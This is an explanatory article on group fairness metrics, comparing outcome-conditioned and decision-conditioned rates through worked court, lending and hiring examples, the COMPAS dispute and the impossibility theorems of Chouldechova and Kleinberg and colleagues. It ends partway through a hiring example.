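# Choosing a group fairness metric: people who share an outcome versus people who share a decision

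## What do the two kinds of fairness metric compare?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on statistical predictions treat groups of people fairly. Banks use such predictions to decide whom to lend to, and some American courts consult them before deciding whom to jail until trial. A group fairness metric is a rate that an auditor calculates for each group, such as women and men or Black and white defendants, and then compares across groups. If the rates match, the decisions pass that metric.

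*A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (Hertweck and Heitz, 2021) mentions an auditing toolkit advertised as having more than 71 metrics. Most of the metrics people argue about make one of two comparisons. The first kind looks at people who share an actual outcome and checks whether the groups received the same decisions. The second looks at people who received the same decision and checks whether the groups had the same outcomes. The two kinds compare different people, and a single set of decisions can pass one check exactly and fail the other badly.

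### From a prediction to a decision

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2021) sets out a notation that covers most of the cases in the literature. A model takes facts known about a person at the time, such as a criminal record or credit history, and produces a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely some outcome is. The decision-maker then acts on the score, commonly by treating everyone above a cut-off one way and everyone below it another.

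The outcome, written Y, is what is true of the person or would happen to them. The decision, written D, is what the decision-maker does to them. Each is either 1 or 0. In pretrial detention, Y = 1 means the person would be rearrested if released, and D = 1 means the court detains them. In lending, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and D = 1 means the bank grants the loan. Mitchell and colleagues code Y and D so that a decision is correct whenever the two are equal. A decision subject is anyone the court or bank decides about, whichever way it decides. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom Y = 1.

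This picture is simplified, since a real judge can also set bail or order supervised release, and a real lender can vary the interest rate. The condition "if released" creates a bigger difficulty. A person in jail has no opportunity to be rearrested, so for everyone the court detains, Y is what would have happened, which nobody can observe. The writer of a made-up example can stipulate these missing outcomes, but an auditor with real court records has to estimate them or leave those people out.

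### The two-by-two table

Suppose a court deals with 1,000 arrested people from group A and 1,000 from group B. The base rate is 50% in A and 20% in B. In both groups the court detains 80% of the people who would face rearrest and 20% of the people who would not. Crossing the decision with the outcome gives these counts:

| | A: would be rearrested (Y = 1) | A: would not (Y = 0) | A: total | B: would be rearrested (Y = 1) | B: would not (Y = 0) | B: total |
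|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detained (D = 1) | 400 | 100 | 500 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Released (D = 0) | 100 | 400 | 500 | 40 | 640 | 680 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. Its four inner cells contain the true positives (correct detentions), false positives (mistaken detentions), false negatives (released people who would be rearrested), and true negatives (all other released people).

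Hertweck and Heitz point to experiments in which people needed time to understand confusion matrices. They propose a simpler approach, which is to ask which part of the population a metric covers and then what it measures among those people. The people it covers make up the metric's denominator.

An outcome population is a group of decision subjects who share an actual outcome. The people who would not face rearrest, 500 in A and 800 in B, form one column. The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of them whom the court detains, where the bar means "given". The court detains 100 of the 500 in A and 160 of the 800 in B, so the rate is 20% in both groups. The false negative rate, P(D = 0 | Y = 1), is the share of people in the other column, those who would face rearrest, whom the court releases. The court releases 100 of the 500 in A and 40 of the 200 in B, so this rate is also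 20% in both groups.

An outcome-conditioned metric compares groups among people who share an outcome. The two basic ones are equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, and equalized odds requires both. The court in the example satisfies equalized odds exactly.

The metrics along the rows are calculated among decision recipients, people who received the same decision. The court detains 500 people in A and 320 in B. The positive predictive value is the share of these detainees who would have been rearrested, P(Y = 1 | D = 1). It is 80% in A (400 of 500) and 50% in B (160 of 320). Its complement, the false discovery rate, is the share who would not have been rearrested, which is 20% in A and 50% in B.

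In the released row, the false omission rate, P(Y = 1 | D = 0), is the share of people who would be rearrested. It is 20% in A (100 out of 500) and about 6% in B (40 out of 680). Decision-conditioned metrics compare the groups along the rows. The court's decisions violate both predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values, and sufficiency, which also requires equal false omission rates.

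| Rate | Whom it counts | Out of whom | Group A | Group B | One minus this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | detained | all who would not be rearrested | 20% | 20% | true negative rate |
| False negative rate | released | all who would be rearrested | 20% | 20% | true positive rate |
| Positive predictive value | would be rearrested | all detained | 80% | 50% | false discovery rate |
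| False omission rate | would be rearrested | all released | 20% | 6% | negative predictive value |

The last column matters only for reading other people's work. Two groups with equal false positive rates also have equal true negative rates, so requiring one is equivalent to requiring the other.

In this table, the 160 mistaken detentions in group B are the numerator of both its false positive rate and its false discovery rate, and only the denominator differs. The false positive rate divides them by the 800 people who would not face rearrest, and by that measure B fares exactly as well as A. B fares much worse on the false discovery rate, which divides them by the 320 people in detention. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes the second family of rates as the first with "event and condition" swapped.

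The gap arises because group B has more people who would not be rearrested, so the same 20% of them is a larger number, and fewer people who would be rearrested to offset that number. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The paper responded to a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use.

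Overall accuracy does not reveal the differences between the groups, because the court decides correctly in 800 of 1,000 cases in each. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) also lists a third family of metrics, independence or statistical parity, which compares only the rates at which the groups receive the decision, regardless of outcome. The court detains 50% of A and 32% of B, so it does not satisfy this kind of metric.

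### When there is a score instead of a decision

Many tools give the decision-maker a score and let them choose the cut-off, and both kinds of metric have versions for scores. Among people who share an outcome, an auditor can compare each group's average score. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) calls these comparisons balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class.

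For scores, decision-side metrics compare people with the same score instead of people with the same decision. The usual requirement is calibration within groups, which means that in every group, a share s of the people who receive a score of s must have the outcome. Among people with a score of 0.6, for example, 60% of A and 60% of B should turn out to have Y = 1. Calibration describes everyone with a given score collectively and, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan stress, does not show what will happen to any one of them.

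Calibration within groups is slightly stronger than sufficiency. Suppose that in both groups, 45% of people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. Sufficiency allows this because the score means the same thing for A and B, but calibration requires the score to equal the share, 0.45. Relabeling 0.3 as 0.45, and correcting the other scores in the same way, would make the tool calibrated. Chouldechova uses "calibration" for the weaker condition, in which the shares must match across groups but need not equal the score.

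Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score need not give predictive parity once someone applies a cut-off. Suppose a court detains everyone who scores 0.6 or more, and the only scores in that range are 0.6 and 0.9. In one group of 400 detainees, 100 score 0.6 and 300 score 0.9, so 60 + 270 = 330 of them, or 82.5%, would face rearrest. In another group of 400, 300 score 0.6 and 100 score 0.9, so 180 + 90 = 270, or 67.5%, would face rearrest. Each score carries the same risk in both groups, but the detainees' overall rearrest rates differ because the two groups are spread differently above the cut-off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) accordingly treats calibration and equal positive predictive values as separate notions that cannot be substituted for each other. A developer's announcement that a tool is calibrated therefore doesn't establish whether decisions made with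 it satisfy predictive parity.

### What "positive" means

A "positive" value is just the one coded as 1. *Statistical Fairness*, a teaching text from the Alan Turing Institute, warns that the positive class is often the undesirable one. In detention decisions, for example, D = 1 means that the person is detained, which is a burden. A false positive is a person who is jailed but would have stayed out of trouble if released. A false negative is a person who is released and gets into trouble, and any harm that follows falls mostly on other people.

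In lending, D = 1 is a benefit, so false negatives and false positives cause different harms than they do in detention decisions. A false negative is an applicant who would have repaid but is refused. A false positive is an applicant who gets the loan and defaults. The default costs the lender money, and it can also damage the borrower's credit score, according to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020), the preprint of their survey. Someone worried about undeserved refusals or detentions should therefore look at the false negative rate for loans and the false positive rate for detention.

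Even within lending, the positive outcome is not always coded the same way. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that analysts predicting default commonly call default the positive outcome, which makes a creditworthy applicant whom the bank turns away a false positive. A high-risk label also does not always bring a penalty. Chouldechova gives the example of a risk score in the US federal courts that is meant to guide efforts to reduce risk, where a high score may bring something closer to help. An equal false positive rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which outcome is coded as 1 and how a prediction of 1 affects the person who receives it.

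### Rival names and published slips

The same metric often has several names. Equalized odds is also called separation, error rate balance or, in one paper that Hedden cites, "conditional procedure accuracy equality". Equal false negative rates alone are called "equal opportunity", and equal false positive rates alone are called "predictive equality", which is easily confused with predictive parity, a metric from the other family.

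Predictive parity has a broader and a narrower meaning. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) treats it as equivalent to sufficiency when the prediction is yes or no. Chouldechova uses it to mean only equal positive predictive values. The narrower meaning is more useful because two groups can have equal positive predictive values without satisfying sufficiency. Suppose the court detained only 100 people in group B, 80 of whom would have been rearrested. The positive predictive value would then be 80% in both groups, so predictive parity would hold. But sufficiency would fail, because 120 of the 900 people released in B, about 13%, would be rearrested, compared with 20% in A.

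Some well-known references also get definitions wrong, so it is safest to recompute a rate from the counts before relying on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, as it stood in June 2026, defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait out of everyone predicted to have it, which is actually the false discovery rate. Under that definition, the two groups in the court example above would have false positive rates of 20% and 50%, when both rates are really 20%. Equal "false positive rates" would also be equivalent to equal positive predictive values, which would remove the contrast that the entry goes on to discuss.

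The 2020 preprint by Mitchell and colleagues swaps granted and denied loans in its prose examples of decision-conditioned metrics. Its table also misprints the false discovery rate as P(Y = 0 | D = 0), which is the negative predictive value; the condition should be D = 1. The published 2021 version corrects the prose but not the table.

The Alan Turing Institute's text gives the correct formulas but switches the columns for women and men when it summarizes the rates. In its invented medical example, the model flags 2 of 40 healthy women and 22 of 27 healthy men as sick, but the discussion after the summary mistakenly concludes that the model sends too many healthy women for further tests.

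## Whose viewpoint does each metric take?

Whether the court in the example treats group B worse than group A depends on the metric's denominator. The choice of denominator also determines whose question the metric can be used to answer, and several writers treat it as a choice of viewpoint.

Mitchell and colleagues associate outcome-conditioned metrics with the viewpoint of the people the model evaluates. Equal false positive rates reflect the perspective of "innocent" defendants, meaning only those who would not be rearrested. Such a defendant wants the same chance of release whichever group they belong to. In lending, equal true positive rates reflect the perspective of applicants who would repay. Mitchell and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because these metrics require similar treatment for people who are actually similar, as judged by their outcomes.

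Mitchell and colleagues match decision-conditioned metrics with the decision-maker or the modeler, because of what that person knows. They report one argument that an audit should group people by what the judge knew at the time, since a judge has a prediction but cannot see the outcome. This argument fits scores better than decisions. A judge who reads a score of 0.6 needs to know what it means for that defendant, and calibration within groups addresses that. But the judge does not know the decision, D, before making it. Positive predictive value also averages over everyone above the cut-off, so it is more useful to someone reviewing last year's detentions than to someone considering the next one.

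Hertweck and Heitz divide the decision-conditioned metrics differently. The choice of subpopulation limits what an auditor can compare within it. Among people who all received a loan, approval rates can't differ, so an auditor compares repayment. They argue that this choice also determines which theory of fairness a metric fits. But they discuss fairness only toward the people directly affected, and leave decision-makers and wider society for later work. They therefore treat equal positive predictive values as something decision subjects might demand, whereas Mitchell and colleagues treat them as the decision-maker's concern.

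### Assigning metrics to stakeholders

A well-known version of the standpoint idea goes back to a tutorial by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics* (2018). In the abstract, Narayanan calls the definitions "laden with values and politics" and promises to make those values explicit, but he doesn't assign metrics to particular stakeholders. A set of online notes on the tutorial, also titled *21 fairness definitions and their politics*, includes the general point that different stakeholders focus on different metrics. The full assignment of metrics to stakeholders appears on a lecture slide by Stoyanovich (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness (continued)*, who credits a slide of Narayanan's as the basis.

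On that slide, the decision-maker asks, "of those I've labeled high-risk, how many will recidivate?", meaning reoffend. The answer is the positive predictive value. The defendant asks, "how likely am I to be incorrectly classified high-risk?" Society asks whether the selected set is demographically balanced, which corresponds to statistical parity, with positive interventions as the suggested context. A later version of the slide omits society and has the decision-maker ask about people labeled low-risk instead. This change matters in the court example because a judge worried about detentions would look into group B, where the court is right less often, while a judge worried about releases would look into group A, where more of the released people would be rearrested.

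The defendant's question is also ambiguous. A defendant who knows only their group and asks how likely they are to be mistakenly detained should divide the number of mistaken detentions by the number of people in the group. The court mistakenly detains 100 of 1,000 people in A and 160 of 1,000 in B, so the probabilities are 10% and 16%. The false positive rate of 20% is the probability for a defendant who assumes they would not be rearrested.

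*Value Cards* (2020), a toolkit for teaching the social effects of machine learning, gives students cards that assign them stakeholder roles. The students then negotiate over which model to use. The defendant's card recommends a lower false positive rate. Community members, who worry about safety, may want a lower false negative rate, and fairness advocates may want a smaller disparity between African American and white defendants.

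The cards show two gaps in the standpoint idea. First, the defendant wants a *low* false positive rate, while a fairness metric requires an *equal* one. If the rate were 30% in B and 20% in A, a court could equalize the two by detaining more harmless people in A, which would help no defendant in B. A stake in a rate therefore doesn't explain why groups should have the same rate, and in the toolkit, that concern belongs to a separate role. Second, the community members care about the false negative rate, but they are not in its denominator. It covers defendants who would be rearrested, most of whom would presumably be happy for the court to make more of these mistakes.

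*This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) adds the citizen at large, who wants risk assessments to work properly for every member of society, or at least for most, to preserve general norms of justice. It finds this concern in the news organization ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS. Such a citizen could care about all four cells of the table, and no single row or column captures their viewpoint.

### Two readings of a comparison among detainees

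Mitchell and colleagues associate metrics that condition on the decision with the court's viewpoint, while Hertweck and Heitz discuss them from the viewpoint of the people the court decides about. Both readings are possible because a court and its detainees can ask about the same row of the table.

| Who is asking | Question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defendant who would not be rearrested | How likely is the court to detain me? | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
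| The court, about people it detained | How often was I right? | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |
| A detainee | How many of us are here needlessly? | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |
| The court, about people it released | How many will be rearrested? | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (6%) |

The court's success rate and the detainees' rate of needless detention add up to 100%, so writers understandably conflate the two readings, even though the readings support different conclusions.

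Suppose the court could also identify and detain the 100 people in A whom it released and who would be rearrested. The share of A's detainees held needlessly would drop from 20% to about 17% (100 of 600). The court's record would improve, but the same 100 people would still be in jail needlessly. A detainee who asks what share of A's detainees are held needlessly is asking about the whole group, so detaining other people with better reason can lower that share without helping anyone in it.

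The readings also differ over the people the court releases. The court has an interest in how many of them will be rearrested, but they have much less reason to complain that their release was a mistake. In lending, the refused applicants have the grievance, because they can ask how many of them would have repaid. The recipients' reading is therefore a reason to start with the positive predictive value for detention and the false omission rate for loans. The decision-maker's reading is a reason to check both rates in both settings.

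Hertweck and Heitz's best example for taking the recipients' viewpoint is a car rental company that warns some customers that a particular Ferrari would be dangerous for them to rent. Customers who get the warning rightly expect a higher risk of injury than customers who don't, and if they rent the car anyway and get hurt, the warning affects what they can fairly complain about. Following Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, they hold that sufficiency is appropriate where a decision justifies different expectations in this way. This is a good argument for applying sufficiency to warnings and recommendations. If the warning meant a 50% chance of injury for men and 5% for women, women could not use it as men do. Detainees have no comparable use for the information in a detention order, because they can't decline to be detained, and their interest is in whether the court had good grounds.

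### A formal version: envy before the decision and after it

In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, the political scientists Patty and Penn (2023) express the two viewpoints mathematically. They ask whether anyone would rather belong to the other group before an algorithm classifies them, and again afterward.

In the model, each person belongs to a group *g* and has a private type *t*, a number representing some aspect of their preferences. The person knows both, as well as how the algorithm works, and chooses a behavior, 0 or 1, which serves as the outcome Y. The behavior produces a noisy signal, and the algorithm uses the signal and the group to make a decision D. The person's payoff *u* can depend on the behavior, decision, type and group.

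Let V(*t*, *g*) be the expected payoff for a person of type *t* in group *g* who chooses whichever behavior is better for them. An algorithm is *envy free* if no one would have a higher V in the other group. This applies to members of both groups, A and B, so V(*t*, A) must equal V(*t*, B) for every type *t*.

Patty and Penn's first theorem is that envy freeness is equivalent to error rate balance (another name for equalized odds) when there are only two behaviors and two decisions, and preferences satisfy *group independence*. Group independence means that two people with the same type, behavior and decision get the same payoff even if they are in different groups.

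To see why the theorem holds, write out what a person expects from choosing behavior *y*:

P(D = 1 | Y = *y*, *g*) × *u*(*y*, 1, *t*) + P(D = 0 | Y = *y*, *g*) × *u*(*y*, 0, *t*)

Under group independence, the group affects this sum only through the two probabilities, which are an error rate and one minus that rate. If the error rates match, each behavior is worth the same in both groups and nobody has a reason to switch. Conversely, because the two probabilities add up to 1, equal payoffs imply equal probabilities, as long as the person cares which decision they get. This condition is a third assumption that the theorem does not list, but an appendix gives an exception in which people are indifferent between the decisions in one of the two cases.

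The court example fits the model if Y is a plan to offend that the defendant has already settled on. Suppose detention is worth −10 units to anyone, and carrying out the plan is worth *t* units to a person whom the court releases. A defendant with no plan has a 20% chance of detention and expects −2 units. A defendant with a plan has an 80% chance of detention and expects 0.2*t* − 8. In either group, then, a person is better off planning to offend only if *t* is above 30. The base rates differ because half the people in A have a *t* above 30 and only a fifth of those in B do. Both groups face the same error rates, so nobody would do better under the other group's.

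With three or more possible decisions, error rate balance still guarantees envy freeness, but an algorithm can be envy free without it. Suppose everyone considers supervised release half as bad as detention. A court could put everyone in A under supervision and flip a coin between release and detention for each person in B, and nobody would expect to gain by switching groups. Real courts have intermediate options like supervised release, so the restriction to two decisions matters.

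*Prejudice freeness* starts after the decision and holds the person's behavior fixed. The payoff of someone in group *g* who received decision *d* is now

P(Y = 1 | D = *d*, *g*) × *w*

where the weight *w* is positive and may differ between groups. An algorithm is prejudice free if nobody, whichever decision they received, would have a higher payoff in the other group. The second theorem says that, with two behaviors and two decisions, prejudice freeness and predictive parity are equivalent if and only if the groups have the same *w*, a condition that Patty and Penn call *equal consequences*. If the weights are the same, they cancel out, and only the two probabilities remain to compare. Patty and Penn require them to match for both decisions, so their "predictive parity" is the broader kind that amounts to sufficiency.

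The payoff in this second theorem represents what other people infer about someone from the decision. In the court example, it is better to be seen as someone who would stay out of trouble, so Y = 1 means that here. Among detainees, the probability of staying out of trouble is 20% in group A and 50% in group B. A detainee from A would rather be from B, because an employer who knew these figures would give a detainee from B more benefit of the doubt. Among released people, the probabilities are 80% in A and 94% in B, so members of A would again prefer to switch. The court's decisions are envy free but not prejudice free, and the members of group A are the ones with a complaint.

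This is the reverse of the complaint about needless detention, which comes from group B, where half of the detainees are held unnecessarily. Both complaints come from detainees and rest on the same two percentages. The recipients' reading therefore contains two concerns, one about whether the treatment was warranted and one about reputation. Patty and Penn's theorem formalizes only the concern about reputation.

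An appendix to their paper returns to the decision-maker, modeled as a reviewer who sees the algorithm's decision and then chooses what happens to the person, such as a judge setting bail or an employer considering an applicant. Prejudice freeness now means that the reviewer does not care which group the person comes from. If the reviewer's own payoffs do not depend on group membership, this is again equivalent to predictive parity. The mathematics is the same for the recipient and the reviewer because both depend on what the decision reveals about behavior.

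Patty and Penn describe envy freeness as a concern with an algorithm's "upstream" incentives and prejudice freeness as a concern with its "downstream" effects. They add that envy freeness is strictly an interim standard, meaning that people compare the groups after learning their own type but before the algorithm classifies them. It does not cover whether they would rather have been born into the other group, with its different mix of types. Patty and Penn liken that question to the philosopher John Rawls's "original position", in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will turn out to be. They set the question aside because an algorithm often can't meet a standard based on it when the groups' types differ.

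### Can people who share an outcome have a viewpoint?

Patty and Penn assume that people know what they are going to do, which gives those who share an outcome a viewpoint. Defendants at a bail hearing usually don't know whether they will be rearrested, and their expectations can be wrong in either direction. On the day of the hearing, nobody can list the 800 people in group B who would not be rearrested. The court detains 160 of them, who have the strongest complaint about the false positive rate but can never learn or prove that they would not have been rearrested.

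Defendants who know only their group would naturally ask how likely they are to be false positives. The probability is 10% in A and 16% in B, which is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that would not be rearrested (20% of 50%, and 20% of 80%). Equalizing these probabilities would require a false positive rate 1.6 times as high in A as in B. It is therefore doubtful that a court using equalized odds takes the viewpoint of defendants who know only their group.

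The best reply is that a defendant doesn't need to know their outcome to benefit from equalized odds, because they can reason by cases. The court has an 80% chance of detaining them if they would be rearrested and a 20% chance if they would not. Both figures are the same for groups A and B, so their group makes no difference whichever case is theirs. Someone who puts their chance of rearrest at 30% would calculate a 38% chance of detention (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20%) in either group.

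I find no equally simple reply on behalf of equal false positive rates alone.

The argument holds only if both error rates match across groups, because a defendant who is unsure which rate applies to them gets no assurance from a metric that covers only one.

The reply also relies on averages. Shira Mitchell's working notes, *notation, definitions, data, legality*, quote a blogger's warning that a group guarantee "can lack bite" for someone who knows they are not a random member of the group. In the notes' example, an algorithm selects Black people who have some trait and white people who lack it. If the trait is as common among Black people as its absence is among white people, the two groups have the same selection rate, even though a Black person and a white person who both have the trait, or both lack it, get opposite decisions.

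The same thing can happen with false positive rates. Suppose that, among people who would not be rearrested, the court detains everyone in B with a prior record (160 of 800 people) and everyone in A without one (100 of 500). Both false positive rates are 20%, but a defendant in B who has a record and would not be rearrested is certain to be detained. The 20% would be a reasonable estimate of their risk only if they knew they would not be rearrested but didn't know whether they had a record. Real defendants know their record but not whether they would be rearrested.

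Detainees have a version of this problem too. "Half of us are here needlessly" is an average over people with different records and intentions, and each detainee has their own view of whether their detention is needed. But they at least know they are detained, so they can find each other and bring a case together.

The objection is weaker when the outcome is already a fact and the person knows it. A defendant generally knows whether they committed the crime, and a taxpayer whether they hid income. If they are innocent, they can ask how likely the authorities are to get it wrong. Patty and Penn's model suits these cases. It doesn't depend on free choice, since they note that it also covers people "hard-wired" by their type to behave in a certain way. It is much less suited to outcomes that people can't foresee, such as whether a treatment will cure them or whether they will lose their job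 and default on a loan.

A defender of the standpoint idea could also drop the requirement that anyone occupy the viewpoint. A water regulator owes something to the people who would fall ill from a contaminant, even though nobody can name them in advance, and a legislature can likewise consider the interests of people who would have stayed out of trouble. This answers the complaint that nobody can identify those people, but it weakens the link between a viewpoint and a particular metric. The people in group B whom the court detains by mistake count toward both rates, so someone speaking for them could cite either one and would need a further argument for which comparison with group A matters.

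## Why can the two kinds of metric not both be satisfied?

In 2016, reporters at ProPublica and researchers at Northpointe, the company that sells the COMPAS risk score, publicly disputed whether the score was biased against Black defendants. Both groups studied the same defendants. ProPublica compared people with the same outcome and concluded that the score was biased, while Northpointe compared people with the same label and concluded that it was not.

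### The COMPAS dispute

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores that Broward County, Florida, gave defendants in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to court and jail records. The reporters counted people as reoffending if they were jailed for a new crime within two years, and treated anyone who scored 5 or more on COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10 as higher risk. A judge decides whether to detain a defendant, so D = 1 here means a higher-risk label, not detention.

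| | Black: reoffended | Black: did not | Black: total | White: reoffended | White: did not | White: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk (D = 1) | 1,369 | 805 | 2,174 | 505 | 349 | 854 |
| Low risk (D = 0) | 532 | 990 | 1,522 | 461 | 1,139 | 1,600 |
| Total | 1,901 | 1,795 | 3,696 | 966 | 1,488 | 2,454 |

These counts give the following rates:

| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
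|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False omission rate | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica compared defendants who shared an outcome and objected that the risk labels favored white defendants in both outcome groups. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had a higher-risk label, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who reoffended, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low-risk label.

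Three Northpointe researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, replied in July 2016. Northpointe is now called equivant, and its *Response to ProPublica* summarizes their objection that ProPublica's statistics took no account of the groups' different base rates. The researchers instead compared people with the same label. Among defendants labeled higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so the label meant roughly the same thing for both groups. ProPublica had also published these percentages.

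Northpointe's defense is weaker for the low-risk label. Among defendants who received it, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended, a gap too large to be chance in groups of this size. COMPAS therefore comes close to predictive parity in the narrow sense but is further from sufficiency.

Raising ProPublica's cut-off, which some critics thought was too low, would not have ended the dispute. Chouldechova found that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity at that cut-off and at every higher one, while the error rates differ between the groups across the whole range of cut-offs.

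ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the dataset includes too many reoffenders, which raises the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants from 36.2% to 45.1%. The extra reoffenders distort the predictive values because they change the mix of people within each label. They have little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, since they add people to the Y = 1 column without changing the proportion given each label. If the mistake inflated the number of reoffenders by the same proportion in both groups, the corrected positive predictive values would be about 54% and 50%, so the higher-risk label would be less reliable than either side thought but still about equally reliable for both groups.

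### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova's explanation is an identity that links four quantities in any two-by-two table: the base rate (p), the positive predictive value (PPV), the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). It follows from writing three ratios as counts:

- p/(1 − p) is the number of people who reoffend divided by the number who do not.
- (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of false positives divided by the number of true positives.
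- 1 − FNR is the number of true positives divided by the number of people who reoffend.

Multiply the three together, and the reoffenders and the true positives cancel. What remains is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, which is the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With the COMPAS figures, this gives

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
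- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

These rates match ProPublica's published 44.85% and 23.45%, up to rounding, as they must, because the identity holds for every table. The identity is useful because it limits which rates can be equal at the same time.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the second and third factors are equal, so their false positive rates can differ only through the first factor, the odds of reoffending. For COMPAS, those odds are 1.059 for Black defendants and 0.649 for white defendants, a ratio of 1.63. Any tool with equal PPVs and equal FNRs for these two groups would therefore have a false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

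The actual ratio of the false positive rates was 1.91, the product of 1.63 from the base rates, 0.85 from the slightly different predictive values and 1.38 from the different false negative rates. So Northpointe was right that unequal base rates push the false positive rates apart, but the base rates didn't require a gap of exactly this size. COMPAS also missed a far larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones, which widened the gap.

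Any two of the three rates can still be equal across the two groups. For instance, a tool could have equal predictive values and equal false positive rates if it correctly labeled white reoffenders at 1.63 times the rate for Black reoffenders. The identity doesn't show whether a particular score allows this.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a short proof of Chouldechova's result and identifies its exceptions. When base rates differ, decisions can have equal error rates and equal positive predictive values only if they include no true positives or no false positives. The second exception is less demanding than perfect prediction. Suppose the court in the earlier example, with base rates of 50% in group A and 20% in group B, detained exactly half of the people who would be rearrested in each group and nobody else. In both groups, the false positive rate would be 0%,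 the false negative rate 50% and the positive predictive value 100%. But 250 of the 750 people released in A would be rearrested (33%), compared with 100 of the 900 released in B (11%). Full sufficiency rules out this case because it also requires equal false omission rates.

### The theorem for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, without any cut-off. It uses three conditions: calibration within groups, balance for the negative class (equal average scores across groups among people with Y = 0) and balance for the positive class (the same among people with Y = 1).

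Their theorem is that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available facts allow perfect prediction.

The court's two groups are enough to show the reasoning. Let x be the average score of people who would not be rearrested and y the average score of people who would. By the two balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who would be rearrested, so the group's average score equals its base rate:

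- Group A: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5
- Group B: 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

The first equation gives y = 1 − x. Putting that into the second leaves 0.6x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone who would be rearrested scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions. One is to give everyone the base rate as their score. This meets all three conditions, but a judge would learn nothing about any individual from it. A particular score can still fail the conditions even when the base rates are equal.

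The result applies to both human judgment and algorithms, whether or not the scores use group membership. Relaxing calibration a little doesn't remove the conflict. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the argument requires only that the average score miss the base rate by the same amount in both groups. For example, a score that is five points too high on average in each group cannot satisfy both balance conditions when base rates differ.

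All these proofs take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model, people decide whether to comply with a rule by weighing the burden of complying against what they would gain from a favorable classification. The base rate then depends partly on the decision-maker, who can equalize the error rates and then adjust the stakes until the same share of each group complies. Predictive parity then holds because both the error rates and the base rates are equal across groups.

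If complying is generally harder for one group, so that the same incentive would lead fewer of its members to comply, the decision-maker has to attach higher stakes to the classification for that group. In a court, this could mean a different penalty for the same label, which many people would consider a worse inequality than the one it removes. The approach also needs people to respond to incentives, so it offers little for outcomes such as illness.

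### When the metrics point in opposite directions

The two metrics can also give opposite results about which group fares worse. Suppose a company considers 1,000 applicants from an advantaged group A and 1,000 from a disadvantaged group B. Y = 1 means an applicant would do the job well, and D = 1 means the company hires them.

| | A: would do well | A: would not | A: total | B: would do well | B: would not | B: total |
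|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 425 | 125 | 550 | 140 | 120 | 260 |
| Rejected | 75 | 375 | 450 | 60 | 680 | 740 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The company rejects 30% of the qualified applicants in B (60 of 200) and 15% of those in A (75 of 500), which suggests that it is harder on B. But 46% of the people it hires from B fail at the job (120 of 260), compared with 23% of those from A (125 of 550). A manager who looked only at the hires might think the company held B to a lower standard.

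Chouldechova's identity explains how both can be true. Rearranged, it gives the number of good hires per bad hire as the odds that an applicant is qualified, multiplied by the ratio of the hiring rate for qualified applicants to the rate for unqualified ones. For A, this is 1 × 85/25 = 3.4. For B, it is 0.25 × 70/15, or about 1.2. The company is slightly better at telling qualified from unqualified applicants in B, since 70/15 is more than 85/25. But to get equally reliable hires from B, it would need a ratio four times as high as A's, because the odds that an applicant is qualified are a quarter of those in A.

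No one has to apply a double standard for this to happen. Suppose the company hires everyone with a score of 0.6 or more, and the score is calibrated in both groups:

| Score | Applicants in A | Qualified in A | Applicants in B | Qualified in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 300 | 180 |
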